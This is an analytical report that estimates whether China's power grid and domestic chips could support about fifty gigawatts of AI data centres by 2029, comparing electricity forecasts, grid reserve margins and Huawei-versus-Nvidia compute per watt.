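Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) reports the IEA's latest estimate that AI-optimised facilities will drive about 75% of the worldwide increase in data-centre electricity use. If the same share applied to China, the NEA's path would add about 36 GW of average draw for AI by 2029, which requires 51 GW of capacity at a load factor of 70%. Dylan Patel's fifty gigawatts therefore fits the NEA's path, at least if it means the total added by the end of 2029, but it doesn't fit Rystad's forecast. At the same load factor, fifty gigawatts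 of AI data centres would use 307 TWh a year, nearly twice the 165 TWh that Rystad expects all Chinese data centres to add between 2025 and 2030.

### Why the forecasts differ

Forecasters don't agree on how much electricity China's data centres use today, let alone in 2030. The estimates for 2025 in the table range from 121 to 218 TWh, and estimates for earlier years differ even more. *How China is managing the rising energy demand from data centres* (Ye, 2025) cites a 2021 report in the state-owned China Daily that put consumption at 200 TWh in 2020, and more recent government figures of 77 TWh for 2022. Consumption can't have fallen by more than half in two years while the industry was expanding, so the two figures must cover different things. Rystad says consumption grew by 38% a year over the last five years, which implies only about 25 TWh in 2020, an eighth of the China Daily figure.

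The NEA's total probably covers more sites than commercial counts do. UBS's figures imply that customers had taken up 14.5 GW of IT power by the end of 2025. Ye gives a national average PUE of 1.48 for the end of a three-year efficiency plan begun in 2021. At that PUE, the IT equipment could draw at most 21.5 GW from the grid. The NEA's 170 TWh is an average of 19.4 GW, so the equipment would have had to run at 90% of its maximum all year. This is implausibly high, especially since customers had taken up less capacity earlier in the year. The NEA may include sites that UBS leaves out, such as companies' own server rooms and state computing centres.

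The projection of 800 TWh in 2030 is also hard to reconcile with SemiAnalysis's count of buildings. The data centres it lists as delivered or in the pipeline come to about 74 GW of IT power, or roughly 93 GW of facility power at a PUE of 1.25. To reach 800 TWh, developers would have to finish every project by then, including those due in 2031 and 2032, and the data centres would have to run at almost full load around the clock. At a load factor of 70%, 800 TWh would take about 130 GW of facility power. Either developers will announce a lot more capacity soon, or the official definition is much wider than SemiAnalysis's, or the projection is too high.

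Forecasts differ partly because they were made at different times. Wood Mackenzie raised its figure for 2030 by 295 TWh in thirteen months, equivalent to an extra 34 GW of average draw. The increase came entirely from faster assumed growth, since the newer forecast starts from a lower base. The earlier forecast assumed growth of 17% a year, which implies consumption of about 218 TWh in 2025. The newer one has consumption rising fourfold to 774 TWh, which implies a starting point of about 194 TWh. Official expectations for 2030 have also risen, from 400 TWh in the government figures that Ye cites to 800 TWh a year later.

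Timing can't explain why Rystad's forecast is less than half the NEA's, because Rystad published it only four weeks before the NEA announced its figure. Most of the difference comes from growth rates. Rystad expects growth to halve, from 38% a year to 19%, while the NEA's path keeps it at about 36%. Rystad's reliance on announced projects also lowers its figure.

The IEA's global forecast is even harder to reconcile with the NEA's projection. In April 2026 the IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) and its summary kept close to the previous year's path, with data centres worldwide using 485 TWh in 2025 and 950 TWh in 2030. That is an increase of 465 TWh, whereas the NEA expects an increase of 630 TWh in China alone. In November the IEA raised its 2030 figure slightly, to 1,000 TWh. *China or US, who has the ticket to the finals* (Li, 2026) gives an American government laboratory's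 reference case of 649 TWh for the United States in 2030. Adding China's 800 TWh gives a total 45% higher than the IEA's November figure for the entire world.

The IEA is therefore cautious about both countries, partly because of bottlenecks. It expects a worldwide shortage of HBM to last until at least the end of 2027, and it also cites long waits for grid connections in many countries and slow deliveries of transformers and turbines. Some of these bottlenecks matter less in China, where Flowers and Thompson put the wait for a domestic transformer at 48 weeks, compared with an average of 143 weeks in the United States.

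### Chips, plans and actual growth

The forecast electricity demand depends on China getting enough chips, and none of the forecasts shows that it can. In explaining its forecast, Wood Mackenzie names growing AI workloads and government policy as drivers of the expansion, but not chip supply. The IEA comes closest to testing whether China can get the chips, because its model starts from server shipments, but its figure for China dates from April 2025, before much of the recent change in export rules and domestic production. The 51 GW of AI capacity on the NEA's path would need roughly 20 million chips, more than ten times Huawei's expected output for 2026.

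The official projection may also be partly a plan. In June 2026 the NEA included computing power in a national energy plan for the first time, according to Dialogue Earth, and the projected growth of more than 100 TWh a year appeared alongside it. Planners have good reason to assume high demand, because blackouts would embarrass them more than spare power plants would. The projection also guides power companies and local governments on how much to build, which could help bring about the growth it describes. But the IEA notes that senior figures, including President Xi Jinping, have warned against overinvestment in data centres, and that many Chinese projects were cancelled in the months before its report.

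For the same reason, the match between Wood Mackenzie's forecast and the NEA's is weaker evidence than it looks. Wood Mackenzie published three months after the NEA, gave the same 6% share of national electricity, and cited national targets as a driver, so it may have drawn on the official figure.

In Guangdong, a large coastal province, the electricity use of 307 data centres rose by 18.5% in the first four months of 2026 compared with a year earlier, according to the Chinese news site Huanqiu. That is about half the growth rate the NEA's path requires and very close to Rystad's. Growth has been much faster inland. Consumption at the Inner Mongolia computing hub grew by an average of 66.5% a year over three years, according to the NEA's first annual report on AI and energy, which People's Daily covered in May. The average across all eight national hubs was 39.5%, slightly above the rate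 the NEA's path requires. But the hub figures are averages for past years, when the hubs were starting from a smaller base.

The official total for 2026 should help show which growth rate China is following. It would be about 232 TWh if use grows 36% from 170 TWh, or about 202 TWh if it grows at Rystad's rate of 19%.

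## Power plants and the grid: can the electricity be delivered?

China's power system is very large compared with any of the demand forecasts. At the end of October 2026 it had 4,160 GW of generating capacity, 10.9% more than a year earlier, according to WAM's *China’s installed power capacity reaches 4.16 billion kilowatts* (2026). In 2025 China generated 10,600 TWh, roughly a third of the world's electricity, according to Yew and Wen's *China’s electricity advantage in the AI race* (2026). Fifty gigawatts of data centres running at full power for a year would use about 4% of China's 2025 output.

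China added 543 GW of new generating capacity in 2025, which some articles wrongly date to 2024. GMT8 Press (2026) gives a total of 3,890 GW at the end of 2025, up 16.1%, or about 540 GW, from a year earlier.

Projections of growth in China's generating capacity over the next five years differ by more than a factor of two. The government's power-system plan for 2026 to 2030 targets 5,400 GW, an increase of about 1,500 GW. BloombergNEF projects more than 3,400 GW of additions over five years, according to The Business Times. Official targets tend to be low. In Benchmark's *China’s 15th Five-Year Plan for New Energy System Development*, the analyst Calvin Xu calls the new ones "a policy floor" and notes that builders consistently beat the previous plan's targets. China added about 270 GW in the first ten months of 2026, nearly a fifth of the planned five-year increase. But reaching BloombergNEF's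 figure would take about 680 GW a year, and the China Electricity Council, an industry body, expects only about 400 GW in 2026, according to Webull. The outcome will probably fall between the two projections.

Even the smaller figure is thirty times fifty gigawatts, but that ratio is misleading because most of the new plants will be wind and solar farms.

### What a steady fifty gigawatts takes

Data centres that drew fifty gigawatts around the clock would use 438 TWh a year. Wind and solar farms made up 47.3% of China's generating capacity at the end of 2025, or 1,840 GW, but produced only 22% of its electricity that year, according to Xinhua's *China's newly installed wind, solar power capacity up 22 pct in 2025* (2026). Those figures are enough to estimate how many farms would supply the energy. China added a little over 430 GW of wind and solar during the year, so the average capacity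 in 2025 was about 1,625 GW:

**22% × 10,600 TWh ≈ 2,330 TWh, and 2,330 TWh ÷ 1,625 GW ≈ 1.43 TWh per gigawatt**

**438 TWh ÷ 1.43 TWh per gigawatt ≈ 305 GW of mixed wind and solar**

Dividing by the year-end capacity instead gives about 345 GW, which is too high because it counts farms that had only just opened. Sözcü's *Ülke kömüre veda ediyor* reports newer data: wind and solar farms generated 1,710 TWh in the first eight months of 2026, and their capacity reached 1,992 GW by the end of August. That implies they averaged about 15% of their rating, so the data centres would need roughly 325 GW, which is within the range. The amount also depends on the mix of wind and solar. Solar alone at 15% of its rating would take 333 GW, and wind alone at 25% (an illustrative figure) would take 200 GW.

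China could build 305 to 345 GW in eight to ten months at its 2025 pace, or in about 16 months at the slower pace of 2026.

China's electricity consumption grew by 5% in 2025, or about 500 TWh, to 10,400 TWh, according to Xinhua's *China's power consumption hits 10-trln-kWh milestone in 2025* (2026). Fifty gigawatts of data centres running at full load would use less than that increase in a year. The NEA expects consumption to grow faster from 2026 to 2030, by about 600 TWh a year, as reported in Xinhua's *China's annual power consumption increase to reach around 600 bln kWh* (2026). If the data centres were added evenly over three years, they would account for about a quarter of each year's growth.

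Planners have already allowed for most of the electricity that fifty gigawatts of AI data centres would need. The NEA projects that computing's electricity use will grow by about 378 TWh over three years. At a load factor of 70%, the data centres would use 307 TWh a year, about four-fifths of that growth.

### How much capacity is spare

Annual totals don't show when the grid is short of power. Supply has to match demand at every moment, so grid operators need to know how much power the plants can produce when demand peaks. China's peak load reached a record 1,551 GW on 14 July 2026, against 4,040 GW of installed capacity, according to Global Times' *China's electricity generation capacity hits 4.04 billion kilowatts by end-June* (2026).

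Some of the most striking claims about Chinese electricity rest on this gap. According to Roytburg (2025), in *AI experts return from China stunned*, the Shanghai-based power consultant David Fishman said that China's reserve margin (generating capacity beyond peak demand) had never dipped below 80 to 100%. American grids typically operate with about 15%. The comparison is unfair if the Chinese figure counts every solar panel at its full rating, because panels produce nothing on a hot evening, when air conditioners are still running.

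Goldman Sachs tried to correct for this by estimating effective reserve capacity. According to Wallstreetcn's *Electricity changes the AI competition landscape!* (2025), it forecast that China would have about 400 GW spare in 2030, more than three times the expected demand of all the world's data centres. The article puts this reserve at 25% of peak demand, which implies a peak of 1,600 GW. That peak now looks too low, since the July 2026 record was only about 50 GW below it. If the peak rises by 50 GW a year, it will reach about 1,750 GW in 2030, and the same plants will have only about 250 GW spare.

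By the official measure, which is stricter still, China had a margin of less than 10% at peak demand in 2025. The power-system plan puts supply adequacy below 1.1 that year and sets a binding target of more than 1.1 by 2030. An NEA official said that 1.1 means a 10% margin at peak demand, according to 第一财经's *国家能源局：“十五五”时期，我国用电需预计年均增量将达到6000亿度左右* (2026).

| Measure of spare capacity | Date | Margin above peak load | Approximate size |
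|---|---|---|---|
| All installed capacity | Mid-2026 | 160% | 2,490 GW |
| Goldman's effective reserve | 2030 | 25% | 400 GW |
| Official adequacy target | 2030 | More than 10% | More than 175 GW |
| Official adequacy, actual | 2025 | Less than 10% | Less than 150 GW |

The 175 GW figure assumes a peak of 1,750 GW. The official figures are the safest to use because the NEA would be held responsible for any blackouts. Fifty gigawatts would take up at least a third of the 2025 margin if China built nothing else.

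But the China Electricity Council expected about 100 GW of new conventional plants in 2026, roughly matching the rise it expected in peak load. The actual peak that summer was 50 GW above the 2025 record, and the system ran stably, according to NEA data in IT之家's *截至 10 月底，我国累计发电装机容量同比增长 10.9%*. The grid absorbed as much extra peak load in one year as fifty gigawatts of data centres would add over three.

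Global Times also quotes Lin Boqiang, an energy economist at Xiamen University, who sees the low running hours of Chinese power plants as a sign of spare capacity. The average plant ran for 3,119 hours in 2025, or 36% of the year, down 312 hours from 2024. This is weak evidence, because adding solar farms lowers the average even if coal plants run as much as before.

A national shortage of electricity is therefore very unlikely to stop China from adding fifty gigawatts by 2029, but local shortages could delay particular campuses. In June 2026 the NEA judged supply and demand balanced nationally but tight in some eastern, central, south-western and southern provinces, according to 中国新闻网's *官方：“十五五”时期预计全国年均用电增量将达6000亿度左右* (2026). Huanqiu reported that peak load on the southern grid, which serves Guangdong and four other provinces, broke its record four days in a row in late May. It attributed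 the higher evening load partly to data centres that run all day.

### How electricity reaches a data centre

A data centre draws its power through a substation, which lowers the transmission grid's high voltage to a level the site can use. Connection is quick where the nearest substation has room, and Fishman called it "a non-issue in China" for new data centres, according to a Bloomberg report in The Business Times. If the substation is full, the grid company has to build another. Zhao, Fan and Han report in *China's AI Boom Is Rewiring Its Power Grid* that planning, approving and building a substation takes three to five years, while a large computing centre takes 8 to 24 months. In Gui'an, a computing cluster in south-western China, the local power authorities had to build a 500-kilovolt substation to double the area's grid capacity.

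This mismatch matters for a 2029 deadline because a substation whose planning starts at the end of 2026 will be ready between late 2029 and late 2031. Most of the fifty gigawatts will therefore have to use substations that already exist or are under way. Grid companies can build ahead of demand, but they have to guess where it will appear. According to Zhao and colleagues, some computing centres reach 80% utilisation immediately, while others stay at 10 to 20% for years. The largest open question about power supply is how much spare capacity the substations near the planned campuses have, which can't be worked out from national totals.

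Long-distance lines carry power from the west, where wind, sun and coal are plentiful, to the coast. China's ultra-high-voltage lines run at several times the voltage of ordinary long-distance lines, which reduces the current and so the energy lost as heat. According to the NEA's 2026 report on power supply, China has 24 direct-current and 21 alternating-current lines of this kind, and its regions sent each other 998 TWh in 2025, more than twice what fifty gigawatts of data centres would use in a year. The plan is for west-to-east capacity to grow from 340 GW to more than 420 GW by 2030. *Energy system rejig on AI demand* (Zheng, 2026) reports that the expansion will include 15 new direct-current corridors and that total grid investment will exceed 5 trillion yuan.

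The extra 80 GW is more than the data centres would draw, but every other customer in the east will compete for it. The government's energy plan, published in June 2026, also sets a target for eastern China to meet 70% of the growth in its energy use from sources within the region.

The other approach is to build the data centres where the power is. In 2022, Beijing launched Eastern Data, Western Computing to steer new data centres towards eight national hubs, many of them in the west and north. *Are Data Centers the Solution to China's Renewables Excess Capacity?* (Ma, 2026) reports that the policy originally treated data centres as infrastructure, but that the latest energy plan treats computing as an electrical load that planners should connect to clean power. Ma also found that the largest clusters are in Inner Mongolia and Ningxia, which are among the regions with the highest curtailment,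 meaning wind and solar power that farms could have generated but the grid couldn't take.

Dagong, a Chinese credit-rating agency, reports that China used 94.3% of its available wind power and 94.8% of its available solar power in 2025, both about two percentage points lower than in 2024. The unused power came to roughly 135 TWh, or a steady 15 GW. This waste may grow, since the power-system plan aims to keep national utilisation at only about 90%. Carbon Brief's *What does China's 15th 'five-year plan' for renewables mean for climate change?* gives a target of 4,000 TWh of wind and solar generation in 2030. If that is 90% of what the farms could produce, about 440 TWh would go unused, almost exactly what fifty gigawatts of data centres would use in a year at full load. Data centres could not run on this energy alone, because much of it comes in the middle of the day, but the surplus explains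 why western provinces are so keen to host them.

### Direct supply, prices and green power

Under direct supply, a wind or solar farm sends power to a customer over a dedicated line instead of through the public grid. Since May 2026, Chinese rules have allowed one project to serve several customers and have given computing centres priority, according to Huanqiu. In Zhongwei, a computing hub in Ningxia, the state-owned generator Datang has opened a 500 MW solar plant and plans to add 1.5 GW of wind by late 2026. At the illustrative capacity factors used above, 15% for solar and 25% for wind, these 2 GW of plants would average 450 MW, so even a well-matched project would supply, on average, less than a quarter of its rated capacity.

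Datang's shares more than doubled in a month on enthusiasm for the idea. The company then warned investors that it had no such project in operation, Zhao and colleagues report.

The Zhongwei project should cut the price of electricity to 0.36 yuan (about 5 US cents) per kilowatt-hour, about 20% below the local average. The saving matters less to AI tenants than to their landlords. At that price, electricity for a megawatt of IT power would cost about $0.4 million a year, assuming a PUE of 1.25 and a load factor of 70%. That is roughly 1% of what the VNET campus cost per megawatt to build and equip. For landlords, Dagong cites an estimate that power makes up 60 to 70% of a data centre's operating costs, which presumably excludes the tenants' chips.

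A regional company runs western Inner Mongolia's grid separately from the national State Grid. Zhao and colleagues say the grid's flexible pricing and 67% share of green power attracted the operator Centrin Data to Ulanqab, where it combines wind, solar and batteries with its data centre. The project generates 848 million kilowatt-hours a year for its own use, an average of about 97 MW.

New data centres at the national hubs must get more than 80% of their electricity from green sources. According to Dagong, the government has strengthened the rule's wording from "strive" to "ensure". 廖 reported that new data centres in Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, and Qingyang, in Gansu, already exceed 80%, whereas Zhongwei's whole computing park was at a little over 65% in 2025. These are shares of annual consumption, so they don't measure how much of the servers' power came from wind and solar at any given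 hour.

Batteries can cover some of the night. Under the power-system plan, storage other than pumped hydro would grow from 136 GW in 2025 to 300 GW in 2030, including 140 GW that can help the grid at peak times. The target is for new batteries that provide this peak support to last about four hours at full power. If all 140 GW did, they would hold 560 GWh. Fifty gigawatts of data centres would need 800 GWh to run for sixteen hours without sun, and the batteries also have to serve other users.

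Nuclear plants are a better match for a constant load. A state planning institute expects 20 reactors with a combined 23 GW to start commercial operation in the next three years, according to United Daily News. Running 90% of the time, they would supply just over 40% of a steady fifty gigawatts if all their output went to data centres.

Coal will have to fill most of the remaining gaps. China plans to convert coal plants from running constantly to backing up wind and solar, which means upgrading them to run at low output and raise it quickly. Fishman told Roytburg that if AI demand outgrew renewable supply, China could fall back on idle coal plants, an option he called "not preferable" but "doable".

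### Coal, water, distance and flexibility

Coal's share of Chinese generation fell to 49.7% in the first half of 2026, the first time it had dropped below half, according to Business Standard's *China set to invest $940 billion in energy in 2026, highest globally*. If coal supplied all 438 TWh for the data centres, coal-fired generation would rise by about 8%. That would set back China's climate goals but would hardly limit the number of data centres. Moving them west would not avoid coal entirely, since coal still generates 42% of the power that China's big renewable bases send to the rest of the country, according to Carbon Brief.

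Water supply may limit where developers build. Many data centres evaporate water to cool their servers, and the cheapest power is often in dry regions. Ye reported that Beijing, Ningxia and Gansu require data centres to use water more efficiently and are phasing out inefficient sites. Developers can switch to cooling systems that recirculate water or use outside air. These systems usually need more electricity, which is abundant in the western hubs, and cold weather in places such as Ulanqab reduces the extra amount needed.

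Distance is a stronger objection to the western hubs. Zhao and colleagues conclude that inference is nearly impossible to move out of the densely populated east because it has to answer users immediately. This seems overstated, since they also report that a signal between Ulanqab and Beijing takes only 4.2 milliseconds, fast enough even for some work on autonomous driving. Light covers 2,000 km of optical fibre in about 10 milliseconds, so a remote western site adds a few hundredths of a second to a round trip, which a person waiting several seconds for a chatbot's answer would not notice.

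The cost and speed of moving data are more serious obstacles. An executive at a computing company told Zhao and colleagues that sending a training dataset from east to west over the network might take months, so companies sometimes transport hard drives instead. A company is also worse off using western electricity if it spends more on bandwidth than it saves on power. Companies can absorb the cost of shipping training data once, but services that exchange large amounts of data with eastern users all day, such as video, have more reason to stay near the coast, where electricity supply is tighter.

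Operators have begun to test whether computing can shift to another region when the local grid is short of power. In December 2025 State Grid's Shanghai branch and China Telecom moved inference tasks running on 104 AI processors from Shanghai to Fujian province within three minutes. This cut the load in Shanghai by 50 kilowatts, a millionth of fifty gigawatts, so the method is still far from relieving a congested region.

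China is also short of flexible capacity, meaning plants, batteries and customers that can adjust quickly when wind, sun or demand changes. According to Asia Society's *China Energy Brief*, high curtailment forces China to burn more coal, and the new plan aims to raise the grid's regulating capacity by more than 40%. AI data centres add to the need. Zhao and colleagues report that demand at a gigawatt-scale site could swing by 10 MW almost instantly, and that inference peaks during the day, when other commercial customers also use the most power. In northern Hebei, near Beijing, renewables are more than 81% of generating capacity, so supply can change abruptly as well as demand.

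The danger is that many sites could drop off the grid together. In July 2024 a voltage disturbance in northern Virginia caused about 60 data centres to switch to backup power, which removed 1,500 MW of load within seconds. Chinese clusters are becoming large enough to cause similar trouble. Computing already accounts for 26.2% of the load on the local grid in Datong, a city in the northern coal belt, and data centres use nearly 30% of the electricity in Zhangjiakou, near Beijing. The power-system plan includes a programme to make newly connected equipment stay online through such faults. The programme will raise costs and may slow some connections, but grid engineers know how to do the work.

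### The comparison with the United States

The United States generated 4,430 TWh in 2025, 2.8% more than in 2024, according to EIA's *U.S. electricity generation in 2025 hit a record, again* (2026). That increase of about 120 TWh was a quarter of China's increase in consumption. At these rates, supplying a steady fifty gigawatts would take more than three and a half years of growth in the United States and less than one year in China.

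American grids also have less spare capacity. Goldman estimated that their effective reserve had fallen from 26% to 19% in five years, according to Wallstreetcn. *Goldman Sees China Power Push Giving It Edge Over US* (Murtaugh, 2025) reports Goldman's estimate that eight of the country's 13 regional grids were already at or below critical levels of spare capacity. A Goldman analyst said in January that almost all of them will lack critical spare capacity by 2030 (Insurance Journal, 2026). Some utilities tell data-centre developers that they will wait years for a connection. The IEA estimates that new transmission lines take four to eight years in advanced economies, as cited by Yew and Wen.

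China has more plentiful electricity, but the American fleet of data centres is still more than twice the size of China's. American developers have found ways to keep building even though power is scarce. Ma cites a Goldman estimate that the top American cloud companies outspend the four largest Chinese ones on AI infrastructure by about eight to one, and suggests that Chinese companies spend less partly because they can use state-backed data centres.

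## Computing per watt: Chinese and American chips compared on specifications

The grid can probably supply fifty gigawatts, but how much computing that yields depends on the chips. Dylan Patel values Chinese chips at about 40% of American ones for the same power, and published estimates of that share range from 10% to 70%. The specifications support about 40% for the leading systems of 2025. The share will probably be lower by 2029, because American companies will have installed newer chips in many data halls.

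### Why an older process draws more power

A chip does arithmetic by switching transistors on and off. Each switch charges or drains the tiny capacitance of a transistor and the wire attached to it, which takes energy:

**energy per switch ≈ capacitance × voltage²**

A finer manufacturing process makes transistors smaller and wires shorter, which lowers the capacitance, and it usually lets the chip run at a slightly lower voltage. In a hypothetical case where capacitance falls by 25% and voltage by 10%, the chip could do the same arithmetic on about 61% of the power (0.75 × 0.9²), because switching energy is proportional to capacitance and to the square of voltage.

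SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre on its best mass-production process, according to Epoch AI. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, fits about 224 million on the process for Nvidia's newest generation, Rubin. Twice the density gives less than twice the compute per watt, because voltage has fallen much more slowly than transistors have shrunk. Epoch expects the twofold density gap to last until at least 2030, since US export controls keep SMIC from buying the most advanced lithography machines. Xu (2025), one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, also said in the keynote *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* that mainland China would lag in manufacturing processes for a relatively long time.

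Weaker chips also increase power use in the rest of the system, because Huawei compensates by linking more of them together and the links use electricity. Its CloudMatrix 384 spreads 384 Ascend 910C chips over twelve racks and adds four racks of switches. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 fits 72 much stronger GPUs into one rack and connects them with copper. Copper can join two cabinets at most, according to Xu, so Huawei has to use optical links, which turn electrical signals into light and back. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, counted 6,912 optical modules in the system, or 18 per chip.

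Huawei's long-term answer is to stack layers of logic, which shortens the wires. The company reports that its first phone chip built this way uses 41% less power. But Epoch doesn't expect an Ascend chip with stacked logic until 2030, after the fifty gigawatts would have to be running.

### CloudMatrix 384 against GB200 NVL72

The CloudMatrix is a reasonable baseline for Chinese hardware because Huawei has installed many of the 910C systems on which it is built. Xu put the total at more than 300 in September 2025, and a year later it was over 1,000, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026).

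Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* gives SemiAnalysis's figures for both systems. Computing speed is given in petaflops (PFLOPS), or thousands of trillions of operations per second, at 16-bit precision.

| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 384 | 72 |
| Peak 16-bit arithmetic | 300 PFLOPS | 180 PFLOPS |
| Memory bandwidth | 1,229 TB/s | 576 TB/s |
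| Power of the whole system | 559 kW | 145 kW |

The CloudMatrix does more arithmetic in total but draws almost four times the power. Dividing each chip's 16-bit performance by the H100's 989 trillion operations per second gives about 0.76 H100e for the 910C and 2.5 for each GPU in the GB200:

**CloudMatrix 384: 384 × 0.76 ÷ 0.559 MW ≈ 520 H100e per megawatt**

**GB200 NVL72: 72 × 2.5 ÷ 0.145 MW ≈ 1,240 H100e per megawatt**

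The Chinese system therefore does about 42% as much arithmetic per watt as the American one, close to Dylan Patel's figure of 0.4. The two figures are not independent, because Patel's firm estimated the power use of both systems.

The inputs for the CloudMatrix are slightly uncertain. Huawei's figure of 300 PFLOPS implies 0.79 H100e per chip, while Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, use a lower chip rating that gives 0.76. Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis have raised their estimate of the system's power draw to 4.1 times that of the GB200, or about 595 kW, and ChinaTalk uses 600 kW. Different combinations of these inputs give between 490 and 540 H100e per megawatt, so 520 is a fair middle value. TSMC made most of the existing 910C dies on its 7-nanometre process before Huawei lost that supply, so the system's efficiency is only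 a rough guide to what Huawei can achieve with dies from SMIC.

Most of the gap comes from the chips. Blablová and Rahman list 1,142 billion 16-bit operations per joule for the 910C, which is 0.51 times the 2,250 billion they list for Nvidia's B200, the standalone version of the GB200's GPU. The optical links probably explain much of the drop from 0.51 to 0.42. TechRadar's *Huawei Ascend 960 SuperPoD aims to surpass Nvidia AI hardware in China* reports that a newer Huawei system replaces about 48,000 ordinary optical modules with 5,500 components placed next to the processors, saving more than 550 kW, or about 11.5 watts per module removed. If the CloudMatrix's modules draw a similar amount, they take roughly 80 kW, a seventh of the system's power. Even without them, the CloudMatrix would do only half as much arithmetic per watt as the GB200.

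If there were enough chips to use all 40 GW of IT power in a fifty-gigawatt buildout, and all of it went to AI systems, the two designs would give:

**CloudMatrix 384: 40,000 MW × 520 ≈ 21 million H100e**

**GB200 NVL72: 40,000 MW × 1,240 ≈ 50 million H100e**

If AI systems get only 87% of IT power, as ChinaTalk assumes, these totals would fall to 18 million and 43 million. The first case needs about 27 million Ascend 910C chips, more than the earlier estimate of 20 million, mainly because the 910C is rated at 700 watts instead of a kilowatt.

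### Why published estimates range from 10% to 70%

The lowest estimate, from Goldman Sachs, puts the compute per watt of Chinese chips at 10 to 30% of that of imported ones, according to World Journal. Zuhair's *China Is Actually Subsidizing Electricity to Cover Up the ‘Terrible’ Power Efficiency* cites a Financial Times report that Chinese chips were 30 to 50% less power-efficient than Nvidia's H20, or 50 to 70% as efficient. These estimates can all be roughly right, though they seem to conflict, because they compare different things.

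Number format can change the ratio by a factor of four. AI developers increasingly run models with 8-bit or 4-bit numbers, which lose a little accuracy but need much less arithmetic circuitry and memory. Nvidia's recent chips roughly double their speed each time the number of bits halves, while the 910C has no native support for 8-bit or 4-bit floating-point numbers. If the 910C has to do the same job in 16 bits, the CloudMatrix's 42% falls to about 21% against a GB200 running at 8 bits and about 10% at 4 bits. That covers most of Goldman's range. The drop should be smaller for work that can use 8-bit integers, which the 910C supports.

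The choice of Nvidia chip matters almost as much. China can't legally buy the GB200, so the H200 is the more relevant alternative. ChinaTalk allows 10.58 kW for a server with eight H200s and its share of the network. An H200 has the same peak arithmetic speed as an H100, so this gives about 760 H100e per megawatt. The CloudMatrix provides 69% as much computing per megawatt. Forty gigawatts of H200 servers would provide 30 million H100e, which is much closer to the Chinese total than to the GB200 total.

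The Financial Times figure probably describes inference, where memory bandwidth often limits speed. It can't refer to peak arithmetic, because the 910C does about three times as much arithmetic per watt as the H20, which Nvidia cut to about 0.15 H100e to stay under US export limits and rates at 400 watts. But the H20 kept fast memory that delivers 4 TB/s, while the 910C delivers 3.2 TB/s on 700 watts, or 54% less per watt.

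| Chinese hardware | Nvidia hardware | Measure | Chinese share of Nvidia's figure per watt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 910C chip | H100 chip | 16-bit arithmetic | 81% |
| CloudMatrix 384 | H200 servers and network | 16-bit arithmetic | 69% |
| 910C chip | B200 chip | 16-bit arithmetic | 51% |
| CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 | 16-bit arithmetic | 42% |
| CloudMatrix 384 at 16 bits | GB200 NVL72 at 8 bits | Operations | 21% |
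| CloudMatrix 384 at 16 bits | GB200 NVL72 at 4 bits | Operations | 10% |
| 910C chip | H20 chip | Memory bandwidth | 46% |

The comparisons between complete systems are the relevant ones for the fifty-gigawatt question. Comparing them in sixteen-bit arithmetic is suitable for training, but it overstates the 910C's relative performance on inference in lower-precision formats.

### Memory bandwidth

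An AI model answers a request in two stages. In prefill, the chip processes the whole prompt at once, doing a lot of arithmetic for each byte it reads from memory. In decode, it writes the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and reads the model's parameters from memory again for each token.

If a chip has to read 100 GB of parameters for each token (an illustrative figure), 3.2 TB/s of memory bandwidth lets it do so 32 times a second. Each user then gets at most 32 tokens a second, however fast the logic dies are. The chip can serve many users in the same pass, which uses more of its arithmetic capacity, but each user also needs memory for their conversation so far. Memory bandwidth per watt is therefore often a better guide to decode performance than arithmetic per watt.

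The CloudMatrix compares better with the GB200 on this measure, with about 2,200 TB/s per megawatt against about 3,970, or 55% as much. Using the newer, higher power estimate, Patel and colleagues get a slightly lower ratio, and say the CloudMatrix needs 1.9 times as much power for the same bandwidth. The systems are nearly level on memory capacity, where the CloudMatrix needs 1.2 times as much power per terabyte.

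CloudMatrix systems using 40 GW of IT power would have as much memory bandwidth as about 27 million H100s, but only as much arithmetic performance as 21 million. GB200 systems using the same power would match about 48 million H100s on memory bandwidth and nearly the same number on arithmetic.

Training also benefits from memory bandwidth. If training performs 200 operations for each byte read from memory, as ChinaTalk assumes, the GB200's memory can supply data for only 115 of its 180 PFLOPS, while the CloudMatrix's can do so for 246 of its 300. ChinaTalk therefore estimates that a site full of CloudMatrix systems would have about half the output of the same site full of GB200s, instead of 42%.

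Some evidence suggests that the gap in inference is wider than memory bandwidth implies. According to World Journal, Goldman found that servers with Huawei's 910B and 910C produced between a sixth and a third as many tokens a day as servers with the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. The 910C has nearly the same memory bandwidth as an H100, so on bandwidth alone the two should perform about equally. Software probably explains much of the shortfall. Daily output also depends on how busy the servers were, so the figure doesn't measure the chips alone.

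### How the gap moves with newer chips

Tom's Hardware's *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs* gives Huawei's latest plans, from September 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* lists them beside Nvidia's chips. The table converts 8-bit performance into H100e.

| Chip | Release | H100e | 4-bit arithmetic | Memory bandwidth |
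|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950DT | Late 2026 | 0.5 | 2 PFLOPS | 4.0 TB/s |
| Ascend 960DT | Early 2027 | 1.0 | 4 PFLOPS | 9.6 TB/s |
| Ascend 960PR | Mid-2027 | 1.0 | 8 PFLOPS | 2.4 TB/s |
| Ascend 970 | 2028 | 1.8 | 14 PFLOPS | 14.4 TB/s |
| Ascend 980 (preliminary) | 2029 | 3.6 | 28 PFLOPS | 38.4 TB/s |
| Nvidia Rubin | Late 2026 | 8.8 | 35 PFLOPS | 19.2 TB/s |

Measured in H100e, the 950DT is weaker than the 910C it follows. Huawei shrank the two logic dies from about 665 to 400 square millimetres each, probably because smaller dies are less likely to contain a defect, according to Epoch. But the 950 can use 8-bit and 4-bit floating-point numbers. It is about a quarter faster than the 910C on 8-bit work that the older chip has to run in 16 bits, and about two and a half times as fast on 4-bit work.

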